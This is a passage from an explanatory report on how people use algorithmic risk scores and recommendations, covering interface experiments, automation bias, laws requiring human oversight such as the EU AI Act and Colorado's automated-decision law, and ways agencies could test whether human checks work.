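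The problem can get worse if developers use past choices to train the next version of a ranking. The two equally good candidates in the examination model were successful 60 and 12 per cent of the time. A model trained on those figures would treat the first as five times as good and keep her at the top. The developers could correct this by dividing each figure by the chance that the employer read the application, since 60 ÷ 1 and 12 ÷ 0.2 both equal 60. But they would need to vary the order at random, as Expedia did, to estimate those chances reliably. The correction also fails for positions that nobody reads, because it would mean dividing zero by zero.

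Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of feedback may have influenced the TaskRabbit rankings they collected. Workers near the top get more jobs and so complete more tasks, and the participants preferred workers who had completed more tasks.

Sometimes another source records the outcome. In the Colorado child-protection trial, hospital records showed harm to children whom the teams had not investigated. Employers rarely have such records because rejected applicants go to work elsewhere.

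An employer could instead read a random sample of the low-ranked applications. Suppose a recruiter reads 20 of the 180 that would otherwise go unread and finds three people worth interviewing. The best estimate is then 27 such people among the 180, but the sample is so small that the true number could be anywhere from about 6 to 68. Repeating the check for each vacancy would make the estimate more precise and give developers the judgements about low-ranked applicants that they need to correct the ranking.

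## Tests of interface designs

An agency can change how its staff use a tool without changing the model behind it. It can replace a label with a percentage, ask workers for their own judgement before they see the score, or give advice only in some cases. Researchers have mostly tested these designs on online workers, who had little at stake and usually no private information. A few experiments used professionals: forensic clinicians, veterinary radiologists, judges and doctors.

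### Labels, percentages and frequencies

People can read a label such as "high risk" quickly and without knowing statistics. But it usually means high compared with other people, so the outcome can still be unlikely. In a hypothetical example, a court releases 10,000 defendants, and police later arrest 200 of them (2%) for violence.

| Label | Defendants | Violent arrests | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
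| High risk | 1,000 | 80 | 8% |
| No label | 9,000 | 120 | 1.3% |
| Total | 10,000 | 200 | 2% |

Defendants with the label are six times as likely as those without it to be arrested for a violent offence, but their risk is still only 8 per cent. A judge who would detain only above a risk of 20 per cent should therefore not detain anyone because of the label alone. Most violent arrests are of defendants without the label, because that group is much larger.

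The wording of a numerical risk estimate can affect decisions. In *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication* (2000), Paul Slovic, John Monahan and Donald MacGregor asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists whether they would discharge a patient from a mental hospital. When the patient's risk of violence was given as 20 per cent, 21 per cent of the clinicians refused. When they read that 20 of every 100 similar patients were estimated to be violent, 41 per cent refused. The researchers think a frequency makes readers picture the violent patients. Both wordings express the same risk, so the experiment can't show which group decided better. That depends on how much risk is acceptable. For example, a clinician who accepts no risk above 10 per cent should refuse under either wording.

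A label can influence professionals even when the score it is based on appears beside it. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 kinds of finding in X-rays of dogs. An AI system gave a percentage for each finding and added a red triangle at 60 per cent or more. Among radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start, the chance of reporting a finding was about 24 percentage points higher just above that cutoff than just below it, although the triangle added no information to the percentage. Court records show similar jumps where a recommendation changes, so a designer who adds a label to a score should expect it to change decisions near the cutoff.

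### Showing how sure the tool is

A confidence display is meant to help people decide when to trust a tool. Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy (2020) tested one in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*. Online workers used a model to help them predict whether people had high or low incomes. Those who saw the model's confidence followed its predictions more when confidence was high and less when it was low, but their accuracy did not improve.

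*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists the accuracy in that study as 65 per cent for people alone, 75 per cent for the model alone and 73 per cent for the two together. When the model is this much more accurate overall, people may be no more accurate than it is even in the cases where it is unsure. If the model is right 55 per cent of the time in its most doubtful cases and a worker is right 52 per cent of the time, she would still do better to follow it. A judge who has information the tool lacks might do better than the tool in those cases, and the display could then help her. A study of online workers who have the same facts as the model cannot test this.

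The more useful display for a risk score may be one that shows how much evidence the estimate is based on. If a score of 30 per cent comes from 10 similar defendants, of whom 3 were arrested again, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 7 to 65 per cent. If it comes from 1,000 defendants, of whom 300 were arrested again, the range is only 27 to 33 per cent. A judge who knows nothing more should treat both defendants as a 30 per cent risk. But a judge with long experience of similar defendants should let that experience change the first estimate much more than the second, and she cannot tell the two estimates apart from the percentage alone.

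### Own judgement first

Asking people to record a judgement before they see the advice is meant to prevent anchoring. Fogliato and colleagues showed 11 radiologists the AI's output together with the X-ray. The other eight made a provisional diagnosis before seeing the output and could then revise it.

| | Advice from the start | Own diagnosis first |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a finding that the AI flagged | 71% | 65% |
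| Accuracy, all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy on the clearest findings, AI right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on the clearest findings, AI wrong | 62% | 66% |

The eight radiologists who diagnosed first changed only 70 of their 10,560 provisional answers, including about 5 per cent of those that disagreed with the AI. Their final answers were therefore almost the same as they would have been without the AI. They avoided some of its mistakes but also benefited less from its help. They rated the AI as less useful than the other group did, and took no longer over each image.

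If the figures for the clearest findings are taken at face value, seeing the advice from the start raises accuracy by 2 points when the AI is right and lowers it by 4 when it is wrong. Recording a diagnosis before seeing the advice would then improve accuracy only if the AI were wrong in more than a third of cases, and this one was wrong in about 6 per cent. These differences are uncertain, however, because the study had 19 participants. Overall accuracy is also a poor measure for such rare findings, because a radiologist who reported nothing would have been right 93 per cent of the time.

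The radiologists may have anchored less on the advice when a finding was critical to the animal's health. Of the flagged findings that were not critical, those who saw the advice from the start reported 76 per cent and the others 65 per cent. For critical findings, the shares were 67 and 65 per cent. A hospital that wants to prevent anchoring on dangerous conditions might therefore gain less from this design than the overall figures suggest.

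Experiments with lay people have had mixed results. Fogliato and colleagues note that Green and Chen found a marginal improvement in predictions when participants made their own before seeing the algorithm's, while the re-arrest study found no difference.

### Making people think before they accept advice

Recording an answer first is one form of cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes people think before they accept advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) tested it alongside two others. In one, participants had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion, and in the other they had to wait 30 seconds for it. The 199 participants, all from Amazon Mechanical Turk, looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. The researchers set the AI to identify the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time.

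| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing made people much better at resisting wrong advice, but it did not improve their overall accuracy, which stayed far below the AI's 75 per cent. Because the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these results imply that people's accuracy when it was right fell from about 72 to 67 per cent.

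On these rough figures, forcing would lower overall accuracy by about 3 points if the AI were wrong in 10 per cent of cases, and raise it by about 5 points if the AI were wrong in 40 per cent. An agency that introduces forcing to protect people from a fairly accurate tool's errors could end up with worse decisions. It might still accept this if those errors were unusually harmful.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. People with a high "need for cognition", meaning that they enjoy demanding thought, showed the clearest dislike. They trusted the AI less under forcing and were less keen to use it, although they also benefited most. When the advice was wrong, their rate of fully correct answers rose from 2 to 11 per cent, while the rise among other participants was small and not statistically significant. Buçinca and colleagues warn that forcing could widen gaps between the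 two groups. Their warning is based on the harder part of the task, choosing the best replacement. In picking out the ingredient, the groups improved by similar amounts, 21 and 17 points.

The participants also had a financial reason to dislike delays. They received a flat $2.50, and only the best performer in each batch earned a bonus, so anyone who thought for longer earned less per hour. Kaur and colleagues point out that money, rather than the seriousness of the decision, can become the main motive in such studies. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes the view that professionals in medicine and law may be more willing to put up with such obstacles. But these professionals also have more cases to get through, and a 30-second wait before each of 60 X-rays would add half an hour to a two-hour reading list.

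### Explanations

Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations help people notice when an AI's reasoning is bad. They had 1,626 online workers judge whether reviews of beer or books were positive or answer law-school entrance questions, and picked questions on which the AI and people were about equally accurate. In every version of the experiment, workers with the AI's help did better than people or the AI alone. Adding explanations to a display of the AI's answer and its confidence did not measurably improve their results, because the explanations led workers to accept more of the AI's wrong answers as well as more of its right ones.

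Earlier experiments had found that explanations improved accuracy, but the AI in those experiments was usually much more accurate than the people. In Lai and Tan's study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51 per cent of the time, the AI 87 per cent, and the two together 75 per cent. Suppose a worker and an AI disagree about 100 yes-or-no questions and the AI is right on 80 of them. If an explanation makes her accept 70 per cent of both its right and its wrong answers, instead of 50 per cent, she gains 16 right answers and loses 4. The explanation seems to have improved her judgement, but telling her to follow the AI more often would have worked equally well. If the AI were right on only 50 of the questions, she would gain 10 right answers and lose 10.

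Some designers go further and show people the whole model. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 online workers estimated the prices of New York apartments. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some saw the formula behind them. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so the two extra bathrooms in a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment raised its predicted price by $700,000. In the first two experiments, people who saw the formula corrected this overestimate less than people who didn't. They were also no more likely to follow the model on ordinary apartments, where following it would have helped them. Seeing the formula helped people guess what a simple model would predict, but it did not improve their own price estimates.

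Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. In the third experiment, participants priced every apartment themselves before they learned of the model, and showing them the formula then did no harm. This is a reason for an agency that wants to show people how its model works to ask for their own judgement first.

Explanations can help people catch an AI's mistakes when they make its answers easy to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues gave online participants mazes to solve with an AI's help. In difficult mazes, people who saw the AI's route highlighted were less likely to accept a wrong answer than people who saw only the answer. Checking whether a highlighted route hits a wall is much less work than solving the maze. In easy mazes, people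 could easily check the answer without the explanation, and it made little difference.

*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports a similar pattern in two experiments, with 264 and 210 participants, on finding shortest paths and correcting spelling and grammar. Partial explanations, which left people some of the thinking to do, reduced their reliance on wrong suggestions, but full explanations reduced it more. In both tasks, people can check whether a suggestion is right.

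A judge cannot check a risk score this way. If an explanation lists a pending charge and a missed hearing as the reasons for a high score, she can check whether the defendant really missed the hearing, but not whether he will be arrested again. A list of the recorded facts could therefore help her find errors in the data, such as the false zeros in Allegheny County, even if it doesn't help her judge the prediction.

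Judges had trouble with counterfactual explanations, which show how a small change in the facts would change the tool's recommendation. An explanation might show, for example, that a 22-year-old defendant would receive a less restrictive recommendation at 23. Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022) tested these explanations in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* They hoped that judges would notice how sensitive the recommendation was and perhaps discount a factor they thought unimportant. The researchers asked eight sitting judges who already used the PSA to think aloud while deciding invented cases.

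At first, the judges mistook the hypothetical changes for new facts about the defendant. One thought that a man who had missed two hearings had now missed only one. Several could not understand how changes for the same defendant could point towards both more and less restriction. When the researchers explained that the changes were hypothetical, the judges ignored the changes, because their job was to decide about the person in front of them. The last four judges received more training, and most could describe the explanations correctly, but they did not use them any differently.

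One judge did see a possible use. If a single change moved the recommendation by several levels, he would wonder about the mathematics and ask someone to explain it. He might also ask in court about a fact that had a large effect, such as an old missed hearing. With eight judges and invented cases, the study can't show how common either reaction would be, but it does show that an explanation can be accurate without telling judges what they want to know. Such an explanation may be more useful to whoever decides whether a county should adopt the tool.

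### Advice that allows for human decisions

A tool usually recommends the action it would choose by itself, which may be the wrong advice when a person makes the final decision. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) proposes choosing the recommendation that leads to the best human decisions.

Suppose a hiring tool bases its advice only on applicants' personality types, while the manager knows which job each one wants. Of ten applicants with the same personality type, six want engineering jobs, and all six would do well. The other four want jobs in sales or communications, and only one of them would do well. The tool has to give the same advice about all ten.

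Seven of the ten candidates would do well, so an ordinary tool recommends hiring all ten. The manager knows that the six engineers are good and would hire them even without the tool. She follows the tool for the other four and makes three mistakes.

The alternative is to work out first which decisions the advice can change. The manager needs no help with engineers and will ignore the tool there. Three of the other four applicants would do badly, so the tool should recommend against hiring. She follows it for those four and makes one mistake overall. This advice is much less accurate as a prediction, with seven applicants wrong instead of three, but it leads to better decisions.

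She may follow the tool's advice when it is wrong. Each good engineer she rejects because of it adds a mistake. Two such mistakes cancel the tool's advantage over ordinary advice, and with three she does worse than she would with ordinary advice.

McLaughlin and Spiess tested the idea on 1,083 participants recruited through Prolific, who each decided whether to hire 25 invented applicants. As in the example, the tool's advice was based only on the applicant's personality type, and the participant knew only the job. Someone who made perfect use of either fact alone would have been right 76 per cent of the time. Some tools gave no advice for the personality types where it was least useful, so participants decided those cases alone.

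| Advice | Correct decisions | Decisions against the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | – |
| Ordinary prediction | 76.2% | 19.7% |
| Designed for the cases where people need help | 81.6% | 25.6% |
| Ordinary prediction, sometimes withheld | 78.8% | 23.5% |
| Designed for people and sometimes withheld | 80.1% | 28.2% |

With ordinary predictions, participants did no better than the best algorithm alone. With any of the other three designs, they did significantly better than both that algorithm and unaided people. The designs that people overrode more often led to better decisions, so an agency that chose a tool by how often people agreed with it would have picked the worst of the four. Combining both ideas should in theory have worked best, since a perfectly rational participant would have made only one mistake in 25. Participants made about five in 25 and did no better than with the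 simpler tool.

The experiment was unusually favourable to this method. Participants could look up exactly how jobs and personality types related to success, and they knew that the tool ignored the job. The researchers knew this too when they designed the advice. An agency would usually have only past decisions and outcomes. In that case, McLaughlin and Spiess suggest training the tool on people's past mistakes, assuming that people are more willing to follow advice where they decide badly. That assumption may be optimistic, because in Angelova and colleagues' data, the weaker judges overrode the tool about as often as the better ones.

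Advising against people whom the model expects to do well is also a problem of honesty. A tool might advise against a group of mostly good applicants because the manager is expected to ignore the advice for some of them. If she discovers this, she may stop trusting any of its advice. A court would find it very hard to defend printing a recommendation to detain people whom the model expects to do well. Withholding advice avoids this problem, and judges then don't have to fear going against a recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess cite research by Noti and Chen in which withholding some advice made people rely more on the rest. But staff may assume that a lack of advice means a case is safe, so the screen should make clear that the tool has no advice on that case.

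"Learning to defer" takes withholding further by training a system to choose which cases it decides and which it leaves to a person. Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues (2023) tested one such system on past British mammograms in *Enhancing the Reliability and Accuracy of AI-Enabled Diagnosis* and estimated that it would reduce false alarms by 25 per cent without missing more cancers. The estimate relies on diagnoses that radiologists had already made, so it assumes that they would read mammograms just as well if they received only the difficult cases that the system left to them.

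A tool can also offer a prediction set, a list of every answer it cannot rule out, instead of a single answer. Designers make the list long enough to include the true answer, say, 90 per cent of the time. A doctor might see "pneumonia or heart failure" for one patient and only "pneumonia" for another. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024), Jesse Cresswell and colleagues found that online participants were more accurate with lists that varied in length like this than with fixed-length lists. In a follow-up, *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2025), they found that the lists could help some groups more than others.

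For a yes-or-no decision such as bail, a prediction set that lists both answers gives no advice, so prediction sets work much like a tool that withholds its recommendation when it is unsure. A prediction set depends only on the tool's uncertainty, whereas McLaughlin and Spiess also consider what the person knows.

### Feedback, training and warnings

Individual workers see too few cases to learn much from outcome feedback about when to trust a tool. Suppose a call screener wants to know whether a certain worry signals a 15 per cent risk of harm or the usual 5 per cent. After 20 families that raise this worry, she can expect three harmed children if the risk is 15 per cent and one if it is 5 per cent. Even if the higher figure is correct, there is about an 18 per cent chance that she will see one harmed child or none. An agency that pooled the records of 50 screeners could answer the question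 fairly reliably and share the answer with all of them.

Feedback also teaches people only about the kinds of cases they have seen. In the first two apartment experiments, participants learned the true prices of ten ordinary apartments before the test began. This practice could not have prepared them for an unusual apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms.

Training people to expect errors does not seem to be enough to prevent automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Ihsan Qazi and colleagues studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a course that included training in evaluating AI output critically. Doctors who received sound advice from a chatbot scored about 85 per cent on six written cases. Those who received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases scored about 73 per cent.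 The experiment included no untrained doctors, so it can't show whether they would have done worse.

A warning about a particular case may work better than general training. In their fourth experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues told some of their 800 participants that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning moved people's estimates further from the model's inflated price and largely removed the disadvantage of seeing the formula. An agency could use a second model to find unusual cases and add such warnings automatically. But these participants saw a warning on only two apartments, and staff who see one on every tenth case, usually for no good reason, will probably stop reading them.

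### Written reasons for overrides

Asking for a written reason is meant to discourage careless overrides while still allowing good ones. The best evidence that it changes professionals' behaviour comes from a trial that did not involve a risk score. Daniella Meeker and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing*, randomised 47 American primary-care practices to several ways of reducing prescriptions for infections that antibiotics do not help. In one, doctors who went against the guideline had to type a justification, which appeared in the patient's record. Their rate of inappropriate prescribing fell from 23 to 5 per cent over 18 months. The rate also fell from 24 to 13 per cent in practices without any of the interventions, so the requirement accounted for about 7 percentage points of the drop.

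In that trial, nearly every departure from the guideline was a mistake, so fewer departures meant better care. Overrides of a risk score are more often right. Suppose staff make 100 overrides, of which 40 are right, and a rule requiring written reasons stops half of them. If it stops right and wrong overrides at the same rate, the agency avoids 30 mistakes and loses 20 good decisions. If staff find their good reasons harder to put into words than their bad ones, the rule might stop 30 right overrides and only 20 wrong ones, making decisions worse overall.

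Agencies can also use written reasons as data. An agency could check whether families whom screeners described as "already receiving help" came to less harm, then tell staff which reasons predict outcomes. It would learn more if it also asked for reasons in a random sample of cases where staff agreed with the tool. Staff would then have slightly less incentive to agree just to avoid writing a reason.

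### A trial of two designs

For staff who have useful information that the tool lacks, the two most promising designs are asking for their own judgement first and withholding the score where it tends to mislead. Asking first protects what workers know in every case, but if they revise their judgements as rarely as the veterinary radiologists did, the agency would gain little from the tool. Withholding the score in some cases keeps the tool's influence where it is useful, but only if the agency can identify those cases. None of the published experiments discussed here compared the two designs with professionals deciding real cases.

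Several child-protection agencies could run the comparison together. They would first hide the score for a random half of families for some months, to find the range of scores in which staff choose better without it. They would then randomly assign new families to one of three groups:

- Workers see the score as usual.
- Workers record a decision, then see the score and may revise.
- Workers see the score as usual, except in the range where it had made decisions worse.

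The trial would measure harm using hospital records, as the Colorado trial did. If 4 per cent of children normally visited hospital for an injury within a year, the trial would need about 5,300 children in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall to 3 per cent. The total would be about 16,000 children, more than three times as many as in the Colorado trial. The trial should also run for at least two years, because the radiologists in the study by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues were still changing how they used their tool in the second year.

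The most informative comparison would be among families whose scores fall in the range hidden from the third group's workers. For other families, those workers see the same screen as the first group. If children in these other families fared differently in the two groups, it would suggest that hiding some scores had changed how workers used the rest.

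## Laws that rely on a human check

Legislators and courts have made rules without waiting for trials like this one. Several laws already let organisations use risk scores if a person can check or overrule them. Some require a person to take part in every decision, while others require one only after somebody complains.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems. These include tools that employers use to select applicants, that lenders use to assess borrowers, and that police use to estimate who will offend or become a victim. Article 14 of the Act deals with human oversight. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, suppliers must provide a high-risk system in a form that enables the person overseeing it to:

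- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case;
- stop the system.

The human oversight duties in Article 14 of the EU AI Act fall mainly on the supplier. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A supplier might try to meet the duty on automation bias with a paragraph in the manual, but it doesn't control staff workload, which may have more effect on whether staff keep checking.

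Article 14 also covers relying too much on a score but not relying on it too little, which is known as algorithm aversion. The judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied would on average have done better if they had overridden the tool less often. Training such judges only to be suspicious of the tool could make their decisions worse.

The article requires people to confirm each output only when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Two competent people must then separately verify the match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this for policing and border control. If each checker misses 20 per cent of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, only 4 per cent will get past both. But the second checker adds almost nothing if the same lookalikes fool both of them.

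None of these duties applies yet. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), an amending law known as the AI Omnibus postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates, and the National Law Review lists some of the systems affected.

| Type of high-risk system | Examples | Duties apply from |
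|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems listed in Annex III | Hiring, education, credit, law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in products that EU safety law already covers | Medical devices, machinery | 2 August 2028 |

Software that reads X-rays will usually fall in the second row, because EU law treats it as a medical device.

### When a score counts as a decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. An organisation can still make such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Police and criminal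 courts follow a separate directive with a similar rule.

The GDPR restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives organisations a reason to put an employee at the end of an automated process. To keep this check from becoming a formality, European data protection authorities state in their guidelines that the employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision. But an employee with both can still agree with the score almost every time.

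The EU Court of Justice ruled on 7 December 2023 that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. The case involved SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and the applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the weights secret, and argued that lenders made the decisions. If the court had accepted that argument, the applicant might have been unable to get an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA would not have counted as the decision-maker and the lender would not have known how SCHUFA calculated the score.

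The legal status of SCHUFA's scoring therefore depends on how its customers' staff behave. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. Like the agreement rates for VioGén and RisCanvi, that finding doesn't show how much the score influenced the decisions. To find out, a bank would have to hide the score in some randomly chosen applications.

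### Warnings to judges in Wisconsin

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged a six-year prison sentence because the judge had referred to his high scores on COMPAS, the commercial tool that Dressel and Farid tested. He argued, among other things, that he could not check a secret formula. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It allowed judges to consider the score, but not to use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Judges must also explain which other factors support the sentence. Reports to the judge that include a COMPAS score must carry five warnings:

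- The company treats the way it weights the facts as a trade secret.
- The scores are based on data about groups, so they cannot identify a particular individual as high-risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether it rates too many minority offenders as high-risk.
- Its purpose was to help prison and probation staff with decisions after sentencing.

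A judge who reads this list has reason to be careful, but still doesn't know whether a defendant's score is too high or too low. The warning about groups also applies to her own experience, since she too judges a new defendant by what similar people did.

In *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* (2021), Christoph Engel and Nina Grgić-Hlača tested the warnings on 878 Americans with jury experience, who decided on bail in past cases with known outcomes. The warnings changed participants' risk estimates and confidence but not their bail decisions, and did not help them identify the defendants who reoffended. The researchers got a clear effect only when they added feedback, payment for accuracy and strong graphical warnings. Participants then followed the advice less, but mainly where it was closer to the truth, so they relied on it less without getting better at what Guo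 and colleagues call discrimination.

### Review on request in Colorado

Colorado's legislature has tried to define what a real human check involves. On 14 May 2026, the governor signed its law on automated decisions, which replaces a 2024 AI law (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). The new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 in areas such as jobs, housing, loans and insurance (Colorado General Assembly, *Senate Bill 26-189*, 2026).

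If a tool "materially influences" a decision that goes against someone, that person can ask for "meaningful human review", which the organisation must provide as far as is "commercially reasonable". The reviewer needs training, the authority to override the decision, and enough information to understand the tool's limits and the main factors behind its output. The reviewer must also consider the available primary evidence and must not "default to the system output".

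The law will affect employers, but few of the other organisations in the studies above. Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Law does not think the law covers state and local governments, which would exclude Colorado's child-protection teams. Most healthcare providers are also exempt, except when they act as employers.

Material influence is as hard to establish here as in the SCHUFA case. In its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), the Colorado Department of Law proposed to presume influence whenever the decision-maker saw a score or ranking about the applicant and the decision matched it. The presumption would also cover tools that screen what the decision-maker sees, so it could protect applicants ranked too low for anyone to read about them. In one of the department's two proposed versions, a company could rebut the presumption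 by showing that its employee had recorded an independent judgement before seeing the output.

That version would give employers a legal reason to ask recruiters for their own judgement first. It would also create records of those first judgements, which researchers need to measure reliance but seldom have. But an employer who wanted to stay outside the law could discourage recruiters from changing their minds after seeing the score, which would leave them unable to use a tool the employer was paying for. A later draft, from 6 October, keeps a rebuttable presumption, according to the National Law Review's *Revised Draft Rules for the Colorado ADMT Act and Conversational AI Act* (2026).

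The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would require a reviewer who works without the tool's help and who, wherever feasible, did not make the original decision. The reviewer would have to write down reasons for either confirming or overriding the decision, so agreeing would not save any writing.

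Other parts of that draft were weaker. It treated a full reversal as a sign of meaningful review, so a reviewer who reversed every decision would look best. In one of its examples, a shop's software refuses a customer a credit card. The reviewer finds that the software worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the cutoff, and confirms the refusal without looking at any other evidence. A reviewer who checks only these things would miss every case where the software worked as designed but was wrong about the customer.

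The October draft changed some of the standards for reviewers. At a hearing on 26 October, people still disagreed about whether to judge a review by its quality or by whether it changed the outcome, according to Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026). The rules were still proposals in early November. A lawsuit involving the AI company xAI could affect enforcement of the law.

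### Green's objection

Ben Green, who ran the bail and loan experiments with Chen, examined 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some restricted decisions made solely by a machine, some stressed that staff keep their discretion, and some required "meaningful" human input. Green argues that all three approaches depend on people being able to tell good algorithmic advice from bad. In experiments, people often fail to do this, and explanations and warnings have not reliably helped them.

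He also argues that these policies do harm by making it easier to adopt a flawed tool. An agency can answer critics by pointing out that a judge or caseworker has the last word. When a decision goes wrong, the public blames that person, although the agency chose the tool and a company built it.

Green would put the burden of proof on the agency. Before using an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all and give evidence that its staff can provide the oversight it promises. The public could then review the justification and evidence, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

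This proposal would stop an agency from treating the presence of a person as proof of safety. But decisions that staff make without a tool haven't been proven safe either, and delaying a useful tool may harm families. The child-protection trials in Colorado and Northampton County found benefits when staff kept their discretion, which nobody could have known before the agencies used the scores. A burden of proof would work better if it allowed an agency to run a limited randomised trial to produce the evidence.

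### What a person can do besides catch errors

A human reviewer may be useful even if she is bad at spotting a model's mistakes. In another example from Colorado's August draft, software advises a landlord not to renew a lease because of the tenant's recorded violations. The landlord had investigated some of them and found the tenant not at fault, but the software had no record of this. A reviewer can correct the decision by reading the tenant's evidence, without any skill at prediction.

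Most of the experiments that support Green's argument could not test whether people can correct a model by using information it lacks, because the participants had no such information. Staff who had other information have sometimes done better. Screeners in Allegheny County, for instance, followed the tool less often when it displayed a wrong score.

Human oversight also makes someone answerable for the decision. A tenant or defendant can question an official, demand reasons and appeal to someone with the power to change the result. Many people would want this even if it didn't make decisions more accurate.

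These are good reasons to keep a person involved, but they don't justify laws that count on her to notice a biased or badly calibrated score, since she would need to see outcomes for many cases to do that. Accountability also means little if the official cannot explain the score she relied on. A right of appeal helps only those who use it. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 500 people and 10 per cent of them ask for a review. If the reviewer corrects half of those cases, 475 people are still wrongly refused. In child protection, a child whose case the agency wrongly closed is very unlikely to appeal.

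### Showing that a human check works

Agencies usually start with the override rate, the share of cases in which officials depart from the score, because it is easy to collect. The rate means little without a comparison group of cases decided with the score hidden. Agencies should also count lenient and harsh overrides separately, and compare both across racial and other groups for people with similar scores.

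The next step is to find out whether the overrides were right. An employer could settle half of its managers' proposed overrides by a lottery between the manager's choice and the tool's. Suppose that after 200 such cases, 60 per cent of the people hired on the manager's choice stay for a year, compared with 52 per cent of those hired on the tool's. This would prove little, because the margin of error on the difference is about 14 points. With 2,000 cases, the margin would be about 4 points.

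A child-protection agency could not ethically close a case by lottery when a worker believes a child is in danger. It could instead use hospital records to compare high-scoring families that workers chose not to investigate with equally high-scoring families that they investigated. If children in the uninvestigated families came to less harm even without a visit, the workers probably chose well. If they came to more harm, the result would be ambiguous, because the visits may have protected children in the investigated families.

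Staff may see very few serious errors in a year, so an agency would also have to plant some. Airports already insert fictional weapons into X-ray images of real luggage and record whether screeners notice them. An agency could alter the scores on closed cases and mix those cases into its staff's work, so that the decisions would not affect any real family. The false zeros in Allegheny would be a realistic error to copy.

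The agency must also measure how often staff reject correct advice. Suppose a tool makes yes-or-no recommendations and is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases. Two reviewers each catch 60 of the 100 errors.

| | Selective reviewer | Suspicious reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Correct recommendations rejected | 45 of 900 | 270 of 900 |
| Errors that remain | 85 | 310 |

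The tool alone would make 100 errors, so the first reviewer improves on it and the second makes the decisions far worse. Both would get the same score on a test that used only planted errors. The test would also need to be fairly large, because a reviewer who catches 24 of 40 planted errors could have a true detection rate from about 45 to 75 per cent.

An agency that defends its human check as a route of appeal would need different figures, including how many of the people affected knew they could ask for a review, how many did so, and how long they waited. It should also have reviewers check a random sample of uncontested decisions. If they would change 2 per cent of those decisions, the appeal process is probably reaching most of the people who need it, but if they would change 20 per cent, it is missing many of them.
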